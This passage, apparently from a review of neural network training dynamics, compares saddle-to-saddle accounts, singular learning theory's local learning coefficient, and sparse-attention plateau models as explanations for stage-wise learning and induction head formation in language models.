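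They also found that training often runs close to the largest learning rate that the local curvature allows. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation and removed the effect of the negative curvature. Training on this approximation was stable at the learning rate they had used, but diverged when they raised it by 20 per cent. Training on the true loss stayed stable at both rates. Gradient flow therefore describes such training poorly, at least in the directions of strongest curvature. Training no longer ran close to the limit when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough.

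Language models also don't seem to come near a saddle of the whole loss after the start of training. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked small language models through training and point out that the loss does not pass through a series of plateaus and that the gradient never comes close to zero. A model could still be near a saddle of the loss on part of its data. Before induction heads form, for example, the gradient from repeated passages might be close to zero in the directions that build the heads, while the rest of the text keeps the total gradient large.

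The evidence from the weights is mixed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that the rank of the weight changes rises gradually, as the theory suggests. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the full weight matrices of GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters. They divided the singular values of each matrix by their sum and measured how fast the resulting proportions changed. In the smallest model, the proportions changed rapidly during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. They then changed about a hundred times more slowly, and the loss began a long, slow decline.

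In the language models, the proportions settled while the matrices themselves were still far from their final values. This appears to reverse the order in deep linear networks, where directions settle before strengths, but the full matrices include their large random starting values, which can hide a few growing modes. The paper's explanation, which does not involve saddles, is that each update changes the proportions less and less if the weights keep growing and the gradients stay bounded.

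The saddle analysis still matches natural text most closely in the focus and dilution of attention described earlier, and Chen and colleagues call this match preliminary support.

### Stages as changes in degeneracy

Singular learning theory offers a different explanation for stages. Many settings of a network's weights can give almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of these settings shrinks as we require a loss closer to the minimum. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with loss at most ε above it shrinks roughly as ε to the power of the LLC. With one weight a, for example, the loss a² is below 0.0001 when a is within 0.01 of zero, while the loss a⁴ is below 0.0001 when a is within 0.1 of zero. The LLCs are ½ for a² and ¼ for a⁴, so the flatter minimum has the smaller LLC.

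The theory is about Bayesian learning, in which every weight setting has a probability that depends on how well it explains the data. The probability of a whole region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where for n training examples

F ≈ n · (loss) + LLC · ln n.

A region can therefore be probable because its loss is low or because many of its weight settings are about equally good. Suppose region A has loss 0.5 and LLC 10, while region B has loss 0.4 and LLC 40. With 2,000 examples, F is about 1,076 for A and 1,104 for B, so A is overwhelmingly more probable. With 3,000 examples, F is about 1,580 for A and 1,520 for B, and almost all the probability has moved to B in an abrupt switch that involves no gradient or saddle.

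Hoogland and colleagues looked for such switches in ordinary training. They estimated the LLC at saved checkpoints of two-layer attention-only language models with about 3 million parameters, and of smaller transformers trained on in-context regression. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, and many of these stages did not show in the loss. In the language model, the stages matched separate measurements showing that it learned token pairs first, then longer n-grams, then the first part of the induction circuit and then the rest of it. The method's main attraction is that it found these stages without the researchers having to specify what to look for.

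Singular learning theory differs most clearly from the saddle account in stages that make a network simpler. In the regression transformers, the LLC fell during two late stages, as parts of the embedding and normalization weights collapsed. In singular learning theory, this can be interpreted as a move to a simpler solution with the same performance. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, leaving a saddle lowers the loss and usually brings another unit into use, which doesn't explain a stage that simplifies the network without improving it. However, the saddle account predicts how long a plateau should last and that smaller starting weights should lengthen it, while the formula for F includes neither training time nor starting weights.

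The evidence for singular learning theory is limited because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and because the LLC is defined at a minimum, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence is largely retrospective, since researchers find changes in the LLC after training and match them to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance. In some small models, the two accounts may also describe the same events, because the stages identified with the LLC correspond to critical points of the loss.

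### Waiting for a rare token

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) traces delays in learning to how little attention the relevant token receives at first. In the paper's task, a sequence contains N random vectors with D entries each, and the target is a fixed linear map of the last vector alone. The model has to learn both the map and which vector to attend to. Attention starts out uniform, so the last vector initially gets only 1/N of it.

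With suitable assumptions, two numbers describe the training of their simplified model. One, w, measures how far the value weights have moved towards the correct map. The other, a, is the attention score of the relevant token minus that of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training

dw/dt = r(1 + a),  da/dt = r·w,  r = 1/(N√D).

Attention cannot improve until w has grown, because attending to the right token is no use while the model does nothing with it. After that, each helps the other grow, as the two weights do in the simplest linear network. Zucchet and colleagues note this similarity.

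The starting point, however, is a slope like the one Gibson and colleagues found, rather than a saddle. Starting from zero, w reaches one after 0.88·N√D, whereas at a saddle with the same growth rate, two weights starting at 0.0001 would need 9.2·N√D. A longer context lengthens the wait in both cases, so only the effect of smaller starting weights distinguishes a slope from a saddle.

In simulations, the plateau was almost exactly proportional to N√D. Repeating the relevant vector B times within the sequence shortened it by nearly a factor of B. The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer with Adam on a harder version in which the relevant position varied and an extra feature marked the right token. From the power laws they fitted, doubling each quantity would multiply the length of the plateau by:

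| Quantity doubled | Simplified model | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Context length N | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Token dimension D | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Copies of the relevant token B | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The directions agree, but the sizes do not, and the fitted powers also depended on the optimizer and the architecture.

They also tested associative recall, which normally requires an induction head. Doubling the number of token pairs in the context made the plateau almost five times longer. They suggest the effect is so strong because two attention layers have to find the right tokens, and each depends on the other. Repetition in the training data made the ability appear up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led to solutions that failed on new data.

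Unlike the linear theory, this account predicts that the ability should appear sooner if the relevant token occurs more often in the context. It also connects to earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that repeating some people's biographies helped language models form the circuits that recall facts. But it cannot explain every plateau. Linear attention also stalls on in-context regression, which uses all the examples in the sequence and so has no rare token to find. With separate keys and queries, the early growth rate in that task does not depend on the context length.

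### The 2026 assessment

When attention heads take on different roles, training leaves the invariant manifold of equal heads. Barez and colleagues write that the relationship between this specialization and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is "not yet fully established in realistic transformers". They give little argument there beyond citing Angelica Chen and colleagues' study of grammatical attention. Elsewhere in the survey, they note that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later abilities is retrospective, and that no one has shown that quantitative results on delayed generalization in small models carry over to training large language models.

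The judgment is also fair on the theoretical side. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that a proof of the full sequence of saddles is still missing for most deep networks. The measurements by Sahasrabudhe and by Varre and colleagues partly answer the survey's doubts, because they show that transformers can stall near saddles or very similar points. But those transformers are small and their tasks are artificial. For a fuller answer, researchers would have to train a language model on ordinary text, measure the gradient on repeated passages alone while induction heads form, and check whether smaller starting weights delay their formation.
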